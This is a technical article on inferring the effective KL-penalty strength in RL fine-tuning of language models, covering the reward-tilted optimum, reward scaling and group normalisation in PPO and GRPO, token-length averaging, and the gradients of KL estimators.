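# Inferring the effective KL strength of a real fine-tuning run

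## What the KL coefficient is supposed to determine

In reinforcement learning for language models, the KL coefficient, usually written β, multiplies a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A large β keeps the trained model close to the starting model, and a small β allows bigger changes in exchange for reward. In theory, once the starting model and the reward are fixed, β alone determines the final model. In real runs it seldom does, so anyone who wants to know the effective KL strength has to infer it from the trained model.

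Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, π(y|x). The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a response. It can come from a program that checks a maths answer, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses human raters would prefer. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them. The KL coefficient is used in the third step. The model at the start of that step is called the reference policy, π0, or base model.

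Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for penalising distance from π0 rather than maximising reward alone. The penalty preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their story-continuation tasks, they also asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

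The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π || π0) = E_π[ log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) ]

E_π means an average over responses sampled from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A KL of 3 nats means that the trained model's responses are, in the geometric mean, e³ ≈ 20 times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree, and it is not symmetric. Because the average is over the trained model's responses, the penalty is large for producing text that the base model would almost never produce, and much smaller for dropping things the base model used to say. For scale, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in one task and 10 in another, over continuations of about 24 tokens.

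### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π || π0)

averaged over prompts. β therefore has units of reward per nat.

The policy that maximises J has a closed form. Set λ = 1/β and define the tilted policy

π_λ(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z, where Z = E_π0[exp(λ r)]

Each response keeps its base probability multiplied by exp(λr), and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β(log π_λ − log π0 + log Z). Putting that into J, the log π0 terms cancel:

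J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π_λ)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so J has one maximum, at π = π_λ. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result from the same fact about KL and traces the formula back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result by setting the derivative of a Lagrangian to zero. Lambert, in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π_λ the "reward-tilted reference".

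The rearranged objective also shows that a policy π loses β · KL(π || π_λ) in penalised reward relative to the optimum π_λ. With β = 0.05, a policy 2 nats from the optimum loses only 0.1 units. When β is small, quite different policies can therefore score almost equally well.

The tilted policy is also a very restrictive prediction, because for a given prompt and reward function, λ alone determines everything that training changes. The policy's log-ratio to the base model is λr − log Z, which is linear in reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by e^λ for each unit by which its reward is higher, and responses with equal reward keep their relative odds, however else they differ.

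### Reward gained and distance travelled

Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward among base responses to a prompt. For a weak tilt,

reward gain ≈ λσ² and KL ≈ λ²σ²/2

Both formulas come from A(λ) = log Z. Its slope A′(λ) is the mean reward of the tilted policy, and Dymetman's identity gives the KL as λA′(λ) − A(λ). To second order, A(λ) ≈ λμ0 + λ²σ²/2, where μ0 is the mean reward of the base model. The slope is then μ0 + λσ², and substituting it into the identity gives a KL of λ²σ²/2. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution, the expansion ends there and both formulas are exact at any λ. In that case, the tilt shifts the distribution to the right by λσ² without changing its width.

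Eliminating λ gives gain = σ√(2·KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no policy can achieve a larger gain at a given KL when the reward under the base model has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's (σ is then the scale of the bounding Gaussian). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same bound for Gaussian rewards. The tilted policy attains this bound exactly when the reward is Gaussian.

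*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that in real runs, reward-model score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training, for policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while reward grows in proportion to the change. That argument works for a small step in almost any direction that raises reward, so a straight line is weak evidence that a run has followed the tilt. The slope is more informative, because reward will rise less steeply than σ√2 if some of the KL comes from changes unrelated to reward.

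Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, without a Gaussian assumption, that the gain at the optimum is exactly β times the sum of KL(π_λ || π0) and KL(π0 || π_λ). For a weak tilt, each divergence is about λ²σ²/2, so the gain is again about λσ².

Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to variance 1 under the base model, then used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. With σ = 1, the Gaussian formula predicts a KL of 50 nats for news articles and about 556 for Reddit posts, for summaries of at most 75 tokens. (Within a single prompt σ would usually be below 1, which lowers both figures.) These predictions are unrealistic because at β = 0.03, for example, the formula raises the mean reward by about 33 standard deviations, well beyond the highest rewards that base responses get. At such coefficients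 the KL has to be calculated from the full reward distribution.

### Predicting a trained model from base samples

Knowing the true λ is useful in practice because the tilted policy is only a reweighting of the base model. Someone who knows λ can estimate what training will produce without doing a training run. They can sample a large number of base responses, score them, and weight each by exp(λr), then use the weighted sample to estimate the mean reward, the typical length, and how often some unwanted trick appears.

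Researchers already use this method. Ziegler and colleagues reweighted base continuations to estimate the best reward attainable at each KL. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and reweighted them as an idealised version of KL-penalised training (they write β for what is λ here). Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who write λ for what is β here, express the gain as a covariance under the base model and prove that estimates from base samples converge to it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, alongside prompting, among the ways to condition a pretrained model, meaning to draw out a version of its predictions given some observation. Quantifying this also requires λ.

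Suppose that 1% of the base model's responses to a prompt use a certain strategy, and that the strategy earns 1 more unit of reward than everything else, with no other differences in reward. After tilting, its share is

0.01·e^λ / (0.99 + 0.01·e^λ)

| Tilt strength λ | Coefficient β = 1/λ | Share using the strategy | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no tilt | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | about 7% | 0.08 |
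| 5 | 0.2 | about 60% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 4.6 |

An error in λ can therefore make a rare habit look universal, or the reverse. Someone who finds β = 0.05 in the training configuration and takes λ = 20 will predict that practically every response uses the strategy. If the run actually achieved λ = 2, only 7% of responses use it, and most readers of the model's output would hardly notice the change.

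The weak-tilt formulas greatly underestimate the gain here. The reward variance is only 0.0099, so at λ = 5 they give a gain of 0.05, while the true gain is 0.59. A rare, high-reward strategy skews the reward distribution, and a formula based only on the variance does not account for that skew.

Reweighting has its own limitation, since it can only promote responses that the sample contains. A pool of 8,192 responses will hold about 80 examples of a strategy with a 1% share, but probably none of a strategy that the base model uses once in 100,000 responses. Yet at λ = 20 the same one-unit advantage would raise that rarer strategy to more than 99% as well. Reweighting also has a hard limit, because no weighting of n samples can diverge from equal weights by more than log n nats, which is about 9 nats for 8,192 samples. Ziegler and colleagues found it impractical to estimate the optimum by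 sampling at the larger divergences their policies reached.

### The same coefficient, different distances

All of these predictions assume that training reaches π_λ. The base model, reward and β determine a single optimum, so runs that share all three should end at the same KL. But Ziegler and colleagues found that models they trained with the same β and different random seeds "sometimes end up with quite different values" of KL, which made the models hard to compare. They did not report how large the differences were. To address the problem, they used a controller that adjusts β during training to reach a chosen KL.

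At least some of those runs had therefore not reached the optimum, and a second experiment of theirs suggests the same. On a sentiment task with a known reward, policies trained on 2 million continuations earned clearly less reward than the reweighted base samples at equal KL. Longer training closed most of the gap, so much of the shortfall in that case came from stopping early. Seven years later, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar pattern on a safety task and a summarisation task. Their trained checkpoints stayed well below the theoretical curve, while best-of-n, which draws n base responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, followed it closely.

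Noise accounts for some of the scatter. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, five times with each of two methods for estimating the gradient of the KL penalty. The reward and the KL both varied widely between runs with the standard estimator, and much less with a less noisy estimator of the same quantity. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports runs on a 1-billion-parameter model across a range of coefficients. The final rewards did not rise steadily with the final KLs, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. These results show that the coefficient in the configuration file is poor evidence of where a particular run ended, but the models were small and the runs short, so they cannot establish how large the spread is in a modern production run.

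The formula gives no usable prediction when β = 0. Lambert reports in his lecture that many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Without it, 1/β is infinite, and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however improbable they were under the base model. A run of finite length stops short of that optimum by an amount that β does not determine.

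### PPO and GRPO

The derivation of π_λ doesn't refer to a training algorithm, but real runs need one, and two are very common. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used. In each round of PPO, the current model generates a batch of responses, and its probabilities are recorded and held fixed as the sampling policy. Each response gets a reward, from which the standard RLHF version subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A second output of the network, the value head, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text, and the advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. PPO then takes several gradient steps on the same batch, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowering the others. For each token it tracks the ratio of the new probability to the sampling policy's probability, and clipping removes the incentive to push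 that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (2023) distinguishes clipping, which limits change from a recent policy, from the KL penalty, which limits distance from the reference policy. Even with clipping, the policy can end up far from where it began after enough rounds.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, keeps the rounds and the clipped ratio but drops the value head. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response, without estimating how much each token contributed. Training makes responses with above-average rewards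 more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. In the original version, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty.

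## How reward scaling and length averaging change the coefficient

Because β has units of reward per nat, a stated value means little without the scale of the reward. Suppose someone multiplies every reward by c and leaves β alone. The objective becomes

E_π[c·r] − β KL(π || π0) = c · ( E_π[r] − (β/c) KL(π || π0) )

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so scaling the reward by c gives the same optimum as keeping the original reward and using a coefficient of β/c. Doubling the reward therefore halves the effective coefficient. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimal policy depends on the reward and the coefficient only through their ratio. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the normalizer Z cancels it.

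Reward models differ in scale even when the same people train them with the same recipe. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained reward models of three sizes to score summaries of Reddit posts. They shifted each model's scores so that reference summaries averaged zero, but did not rescale them. The standard deviation of the scores came out at about 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion one and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion one. They used β = 0.05 for PPO at every size. Per standard deviation of reward, that is a coefficient of 0.037 for the 2.8-billion model and 0.026 for the 6.9-billion model, a difference of 40% between runs with identical configurations. (These standard deviations pool many prompts, and the spread within one prompt is probably smaller.)

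### Reward whitening in PPO code

Many PPO implementations also rescale rewards during training. Huang and colleagues describe an optional step, from Ziegler and colleagues' code, that "whitens" the rewards in each minibatch. The code computes the mean m and standard deviation s of all values in the reward array and replaces each value v with (v − m)/s + m.

In this code, the array being whitened already contains the KL penalties. Each token's entry is −β times its log-ratio, and the final token's entry also includes the reward model's score. Dividing the whole array by s scales the score and penalties equally, so β keeps its value. If the array held only the scores, whitening would change the coefficient to β × s. Inferring the coefficient from someone else's code therefore requires checking whether the code whitens before or after subtracting the penalty.

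Whitening has the side effect of adding a constant, m(1 − 1/s), to every entry, because it adds m back after the division. This constant accumulates over the response. In a batch of 50-token summaries that each score 4.5, with negligible penalties, m is 0.09 and s is about 0.63, so the constant lowers the reward by about 0.05 per token. The total reduction over a full summary is about 2.6, against a whitened score of about 7.1. Huang and colleagues found that whitening made their models write shorter summaries, and this constant may be part of the reason.

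PPO code usually whitens the advantages as well, just before the gradient step. If the KL penalty is inside the reward, whitening again scales the task reward and the penalty equally. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, whitening would rescale only the reward.

### Group normalisation in GRPO

When GRPO divides a prompt's rewards by the group's standard deviation σ, it multiplies them by c = 1/σ. In the units of the original reward, the coefficient for that prompt is therefore

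β × σ

and the tilt strength is 1/(βσ). Here σ is the standard deviation under the sampling policy, so it changes as training proceeds. The nominal β of a GRPO run has units of standard deviations per nat. Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference, because σ grows tenfold too.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ = √(p(1−p)), where p is the success rate. This is never more than 0.5, so group normalisation at least halves the coefficient. The reduction is much larger on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

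A run therefore has a separate coefficient for each prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this scheme with dividing by one global standard deviation. Global scaling multiplies β by the same number for every prompt, so one temperature could still describe the whole run.

Training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, changes the coefficient in a different pattern. Matrenok and colleagues prove that for 0/1 rewards the optimum is again a tilted policy, with a coefficient of β / (k(1−p)^(k−1)), where p is the success rate at the optimum. The table compares the two patterns at k = 4.

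| Success rate p | Coefficient with group normalisation | Coefficient for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 β | 0.26 β |
| 10% | 0.30 β | 0.34 β |
| 50% | 0.50 β | 2 β |
| 90% | 0.30 β | 250 β |
| 99% | 0.10 β | 250,000 β |

Training for pass@4 allows almost no further change on prompts that the model already solves almost every time. Group normalisation weakens the KL penalty on those prompts as much as on the hardest ones.

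Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* how standardising the reward changes the optimum's distance from the starting policy. For a given prompt, the distance is about p(1−p)/(2β²) nats with the raw 0/1 reward and about 1/(2β²) nats with the standardised reward, whatever the prompt's difficulty. Both results come from the weak-tilt formula λ²σ²/2, with λ = 1/β for the raw reward and 1/(βσ) for the standardised one. They hold only for large β. At β = 0.04, the formula for the standardised reward gives 312 nats, but tilting by a 0/1 reward cannot move the policy more than log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats on a prompt with a 20% success rate.

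The policy can move slowly on a prompt even when the coefficient is low. Liu and colleagues note that the absolute advantages in a group of G responses sum to 2G√(p(1−p)), where p is the success rate. With 16 responses, the sum is 16 at a 50% success rate but only about 3 at 1%. So the prompts with the weakest effective penalty also contribute the weakest push away from the base model, and a run of ordinary length may leave the policy far from its optimum on those prompts.

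Small groups also limit how far the coefficient can fall. If p is much less than 1/G, most groups contain no correct answer and give no reward signal. When a group does contain one, that answer's advantage is √(G−1). Averaged over all groups, normalisation therefore amplifies the reward by about √(G−1) rather than 1/√p. With 16 responses per group, the amplification is at most about 3.9, so the coefficient on very hard prompts levels off near 0.26β.

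With graded rewards, one unusual response can change σ a lot. Suppose eight responses to a prompt earn four rewards of 10 and four of 9. Then σ is 0.5, and the gap between a 10 and a 9 becomes 2 after normalisation. If a malformed response with a reward of −20 replaces one of the 9s, σ rises to 9.8 and the same gap shrinks to 0.1. The effective coefficient on a prompt can therefore change about twentyfold between batches.

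The opposite problem arises when all the responses to a prompt deserve nearly the same score. A reward model's small errors then account for most of σ, and dividing by σ magnifies them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the rewards came from a reward model, but had little effect when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

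### Mroueh's recursion for 0/1 rewards

σ depends on the success rate, which changes during training, so the coefficient and the policy change together. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where this process ends. He assumes that each round of GRPO solves the penalised problem exactly, with σ fixed at its value under the sampling policy, and he ignores clipping.

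After normalisation, a correct response has 1/σ more reward than a wrong one. Tilting the base model by that reward multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/(βσ)). Write p_ref for the base model's success rate on the prompt, p_n for the rate after round n, and logit(p) for log(p/(1−p)). Leaving out a small constant that Mroueh adds to the variance to prevent division by zero, the recursion is

logit(p_n) = logit(p_ref) + 1 / (β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1})))

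Every round tilts the original base model afresh. The previous round matters only through σ. If the success rate settles, it settles at a fixed point, which satisfies

logit(p) = logit(p_ref) + 1 / (β √(p(1−p)))

With β = 1 and a prompt that the base model solves 20% of the time, the first round raises the success rate to 75%. Later rounds lower it to 72%, 70% and 69%, toward a fixed point of about 68%. Without normalisation, the last term is 1/β and the success rate is 40%. At the fixed point σ is 0.47, so measuring this policy in the original units would give an effective temperature of 0.47 rather than 1.

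There can be more than one fixed point. This example has another near 93%, but the recursion moves away from it, and any round that starts above it leads towards 100% because σ and the effective penalty both fall towards zero as success becomes certain. Mroueh finds that complete success is almost always a fixed point, and proves that every fixed point lies above p_ref.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive Mroueh's fixed point differently in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They show that, with large groups, the normalised reward gradient is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p rather than of the success rate p. Setting the derivative of 2 arcsin √p − β KL to zero gives the fixed point. Because 2 arcsin √p is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1, it increases more when success rises from 98% to 99% than from 50% to 51%.

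At smaller coefficients the theory stops giving useful predictions. With β = 0.04, the last term in the equation is at least 50 because σ is at most 0.5, so training multiplies the odds of success by at least e^50, about 5 × 10^21. Even a prompt that the base model solves once in a million attempts should end up with near-certain success. Without normalisation the factor is still e^25, which is also enough. The KL at the optimum is then −log p_ref, which is 1.6 nats for the 20% prompt and 13.8 nats for the one-in-a-million prompt. It would be practically the same at β = 0.004.

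Mroueh's experiment ended well short of such an optimum. He trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for one epoch at β = 0.1. At that coefficient, the predicted optimum multiplies the odds of success by at least e^20, about 500 million. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. That figure fits the theory only if the base model had practically no chance on more than three questions in five. On individual questions, success rates approached their fixed points but levelled off without reaching them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The recursion describes the direction of training on a 0/1 reward, but at coefficients this small the run's length and step size probably determine where it stops.

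### When normalisation does more than rescale

The rule β × σ assumes the penalty is outside the normalised reward and the group's σ is close to the true standard deviation. If either assumption fails, reward scaling may not be equivalent to changing the coefficient.

Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from each response's reward and then normalise the group. Yao and colleagues show that the expected update for a prompt is then

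(1/σ̃) ∇(p − βK)

where K is the KL from the base model on that prompt and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the penalised reward. For one prompt in isolation, the ratio of reward to penalty is β again, as it was with whitening in PPO. But all prompts share the same network, and the factor 1/σ̃ now weights each prompt's penalty by its difficulty. When β is small, σ̃ is close to √(p(1−p)), so the penalty on a prompt with 1% success has about five times the weight of the penalty on a prompt with 50% success. In ordinary GRPO the penalty has the same weight everywhere.

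β also affects σ̃ itself, and in some groups it cancels completely. If every response in a group is correct, the penalised rewards differ only by their penalties. Dividing by their standard deviation removes β, and the group pulls the model towards the base model with the same force at β = 0.0001 as at β = 0.1. Yao and colleagues used groups of five, in which identical rewards are common. Their runs with the penalty inside the normalised reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, while runs with the penalty in the loss did not. They had predicted trouble from the mismatch between the two objectives, though the runs do not show which part of it caused the collapse.

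Group normalisation can also erase the size of a penalty that the designer put in the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule meant to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses w, and declining to answer earns 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds w/(1+w), which is 0.82 for w = 4.5.

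Suppose the model declines so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer. In a group with a single answer, every other reward is 0, and normalisation turns the answer's reward into +√(G−1) if it is right and −√(G−1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of w. Training then penalises a wrong answer exactly as much as it rewards a right one, so the threshold for answering drops from 0.82 to 0.5. On questions where the model's chance of being right is between those thresholds, training encourages answers that lose points on average under the designer's rule.

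Che and colleagues checked this with a small trainable decision layer on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Once answers were rarer than one per group, the updates had the same direction and size at every penalty they tried, from 1 to 9. No single multiplier describes the change, because σ is 4.5 times as large in a group with one wrong answer as in a group with one right answer. Training followed a different reward, so a temperature fitted in the units of the original reward would describe this policy badly.

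*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward difference, so a response that wins by 0.01 gets the same advantage as one that wins by 10. For larger groups the distortion has no simple formula, but the paper computes it numerically for a reward with a diversity bonus. Normalisation changed the predicted outcome by up to 0.19, and the results from trained 9-billion-parameter models were within 0.01 of the prediction at group sizes of four and eight.

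### Summing or averaging over tokens

The coefficient also depends on how the code handles length. The theory uses the log-ratio of a whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π0(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

The PPO code of Huang and colleagues follows this convention. Each token's entry in the reward array holds its own penalty, and the penalties add up over the response, so the β in the configuration equals the β in the theory.

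GRPO in its original form averages over tokens instead. In the loss that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the code adds up the reward term and the penalty term for each token of a response and divides the total by the number of tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *CatalyticMLLM*, where they train a model to write files describing crystal structures. They average both the log-probability that the advantage multiplies and the log-ratio in the penalty. For a response of T tokens, both parts carry the same factor 1/T, so their balance is the same as with sums and the coefficient does not change. (The gradient of GRPO's penalty has a separate defect, which has nothing to do with length.)

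Length averaging changes how much responses count relative to one another. Each token of a 200-token response counts five times as much as each token of a 1,000-token response, in both the reward and penalty terms. If lengths vary, training no longer settles at exactly the tilted policy, although each response's coefficient is unchanged.

The large errors come from averaging only one of the two parts. Suppose that the code computes the mean log-ratio per token and subtracts β times that mean from the reward of the whole response. The penalised reward is

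r − β · (1/T) Σ_t (log-ratio of token t) = r − (β/T) · (log-ratio of the response)

so the true coefficient is β/T. With β = 0.1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, it is 0.0001. If the trained model diverges from the base model by 0.01 nats per token, the KL over a whole response is 10 nats. Summed, the penalty is 1 unit of reward, enough to cancel the benefit of a correct answer. Averaged, it is 0.001 units, and training will hardly register it. Someone who wanted the averaged version to match a summed penalty with β = 0.1 would have to set β to 100.

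The error is smaller for short responses but still large. In two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, the policy reached KLs of around 50 and 85 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a KL of 50 nats is 2.5 units of reward if the KL is summed over tokens, but less than 0.05 if it is averaged over 53 tokens. Logged KL values are ambiguous in the same way, so a reported KL of 0.9 could be the sum for a policy that has barely moved or the per-token average for one of these runs.

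The same mistake can occur in GRPO when the code sums the reward term over a response but averages the penalty. The effects of reward scaling and length averaging then multiply, so the coefficient in original units is βσ/T. For β = 0.04, a 50% success rate and 1,000 tokens, this is 0.00002.

Averaging only the penalty over tokens also creates an incentive for longer responses. A 500-token response whose log-ratios sum to 10 nats has a mean log-ratio of 0.02. If the policy adds 500 tokens to which the base model assigns the same probability, the sum stays at 10 but the mean falls to 0.01, which halves the penalty.

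## When the penalty's gradient is not the gradient of the KL

So far, β has multiplied the true KL. Training code never computes the true KL of a whole response, because that would take a sum over every possible response. It estimates the KL from the tokens the model sampled, and the optimiser uses a gradient derived from that estimate. An estimate can be right on average and still give a gradient that is zero or belongs to a different divergence. In those cases β multiplies something other than KL(π || π0), and rescaling β doesn't recover the intended penalty.

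### Three estimates of one quantity

Write ℓ for a sampled token's log-ratio, log π − log π0. John Schulman described three estimates in a 2020 blog post:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

k1 is the definition of KL without the averaging, so its mean over tokens sampled from π is exactly the KL at that position. Single values are negative whenever the base model gave the token a higher probability. k3 adds e^(−ℓ) − 1, which equals π0/π − 1. The mean of π0/π under π is 1, so the added part averages to zero and k3 has the same mean as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its mean is close to the KL only while the two policies are similar.

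### Subtracting from the reward or adding to the loss

PPO's penalty is part of the reward, which the code treats as a fixed number, while GRPO's is a term in the loss, which the code differentiates. If f is the estimate, the product rule gives

∇E_π[f] = E_π[∇f] + E_π[f ∇log π]

The first term is the change in f on fixed samples, and the second is the change in which samples the policy produces. Automatic differentiation of a loss gives only the first term, because it treats the sampled tokens as constants. A penalty in the reward gives only the second, because the policy gradient multiplies each reward by ∇log π.

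For the true KL, f is ℓ, and ∇ℓ = ∇log π because the base model doesn't change. The mean of ∇log π under π is zero, since probabilities always sum to one, so the first term vanishes and the correct gradient is the second term, E_π[ℓ ∇log π]. Putting k1 in the reward gives this gradient, but putting it in the loss gives only the first term, so the penalty's expected gradient is zero and any β acts as β = 0. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) report finding loss-side penalties of this kind in several open-source projects and papers, and show that differentiating a KL estimate is generally the wrong way to minimise the KL.

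k2 in the loss happens to work for a single token. Its derivative is ℓ ∇log π, the correct expression, even though k2 is the one estimate of the three with the wrong mean. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model, points out the same reversal: k3 has an unbiased value and a biased gradient, and k2 the opposite. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, suggest that GRPO's penalty followed principles for estimating a number accurately, when its function is to supply a gradient.

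The derivative of k3 is (1 − e^(−ℓ)) ∇log π. Averaged over π, it becomes −E_π0[∇log π], which is the gradient of KL(π0 || π). This is the forward KL, an average over the base model's responses rather than the trained model's. (The usual name for KL(π || π0) is the reverse KL.) The two gradients agree closely near the base model and separate quickly away from it:

| Token log-ratio ℓ | Multiplier on ∇log π, k2 in the loss | Multiplier on ∇log π, k3 in the loss |
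|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −147 |
| −3 | −3 | −19 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 |

With k3, the force pushing down a token that has become more likely never exceeds β, however much its probability has risen. The force pushing up a token that has become less likely grows exponentially as its log-probability falls. The penalty in a GRPO run therefore discourages losing the base model's behaviors much more than gaining new ones, whereas the reverse KL discourages gaining new ones more.

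k3 in the reward is worse. Its expected gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of the forward KL. Near the base model the two nearly cancel, leaving almost no penalty. Further out, the policy can increase the penalised reward without limit by driving the probability of some ordinary base-model token towards zero, because the forward KL then goes to infinity.

### The cost of later tokens

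Even k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient only for each token taken separately. In the gradient of the whole-response KL, the multiplier on a token's ∇log π is the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, because an early choice affects how far the model diverges later. A loss-side penalty includes only the token's own log-ratio. Tang and Munos list this as a second pitfall and describe the result as a partial gradient at best.

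The missing terms can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the first token of a response is A or B, each with probability 50% under the base model. After B, the reward is always 0.9. After A, the reward is 1 if the second token is a particular token that the base model picks 1% of the time, and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, the tilted policy picks A only 2.7% of the time, because earning the full reward after A adds more than 4 nats of KL.

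A token-by-token penalty leaves the second token's KL out of the first choice. Training settles on a policy where each token's odds depend on the expected reward of continuing. After A, the model produces the rare second token 99.6% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.996 for A and 0.9 for B, and the model picks A 72% of the time. Its KL from the base model is 3.4 nats, compared with 0.7 for the tilted policy, even though β is the same and the gradient is correct at every token.

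### Experiments with four configurations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They first tested a small model of binary sequences, where they could calculate the true gradient. Using 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, they confirmed that only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient and that k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

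They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style maths questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was on-policy: each update used responses from the current model. The model generated five responses per prompt, and the baseline for each was the mean reward of the other four. They left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would have rescaled β.

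| Configuration | Expected on-policy gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL of the whole response | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL of the whole response minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

Using k1 in the loss causes instability even though the term averages to zero. Shah and colleagues attribute this to added variance. Differentiating β·k1 has the same effect as subtracting β from every token's advantage. With 0/1 rewards and β = 1, no advantage stays positive, so each update pushes down every sampled response, including correct ones. These pushes cancel on average but not within a single batch.

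Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text and a figure caption conflict on whether the run at 0.1 was stable. When its training was stable, Qwen performed about as well as it did with no penalty, as the theory predicts.

Both stable configurations scored higher at lower β. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on both models. Qwen's average relative gain was 6.21% on two maths benchmarks and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more on maths (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Shah and colleagues attribute these gains to the unbiased gradient of k1 in the reward.

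That explanation is plausible, but the comparison holds β fixed and lets the distance from the base model vary. In their measurements on Qwen, the forward KL from the base model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected of a penalty that targets it. Since weaker penalties did better throughout, some of the gain may come from k3 restraining the model more strongly at β = 0.05. The authors say that their KL and entropy measurements do not directly explain the difference in performance.

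A smaller test supports their account somewhat better. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss gives both terms of the product rule, so the gradient is correct for k3 too. In 150-step Qwen runs at β = 0.1, this version of k3 outperformed k3 in the loss alone and did best on the science questions. On a code-reasoning task with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance, though training with no penalty did best.

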